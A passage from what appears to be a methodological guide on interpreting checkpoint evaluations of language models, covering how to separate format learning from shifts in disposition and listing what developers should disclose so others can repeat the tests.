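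Results are hardest to interpret when the letter score, the controls and the generated replies all jump at the same checkpoint. This is plausible at the start of midtraining, when new data can teach the format and change the disposition together. Giving the earlier and later checkpoints the same practice with the format helps separate these effects. If the earlier checkpoint then scores as high as the later one, the letter score gives no evidence of a shift beyond the format. If a gap remains and the practice did not change the cloze margins, some of the jump probably reflects a change in disposition.

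Sometimes the tests won't settle the matter. The tester should then publish the conflicting curves and call the result unresolved.

### What to disclose

Other researchers can repeat most of these tests without retraining anything if the developer publishes:

- the full prompts, including spaces, option order and worked examples, and the exact strings scored;
- the unnormalised log-probability of every listed answer, for every item and checkpoint, with its length in tokens and bytes;
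- the generated texts, or their labels where the texts are too dangerous to release, with the decoding settings, stopping rule and length limit;
- the judge's version and prompt, with separate counts of refusals, harmful replies, irrelevant text and incoherent text;
- the scores on the control items, and the results in each option order;
- the noise estimate, the number of checkpoints examined, and which tests the developer planned before seeing the scores;
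- any practice data and training settings, with the scores and cloze margins before and after;
- the number of training runs, and the steps at which the data mix, learning rate or document length changed;
- what the model trained on last, which Lu and colleagues recommend reporting alongside any checkpoint's scores.
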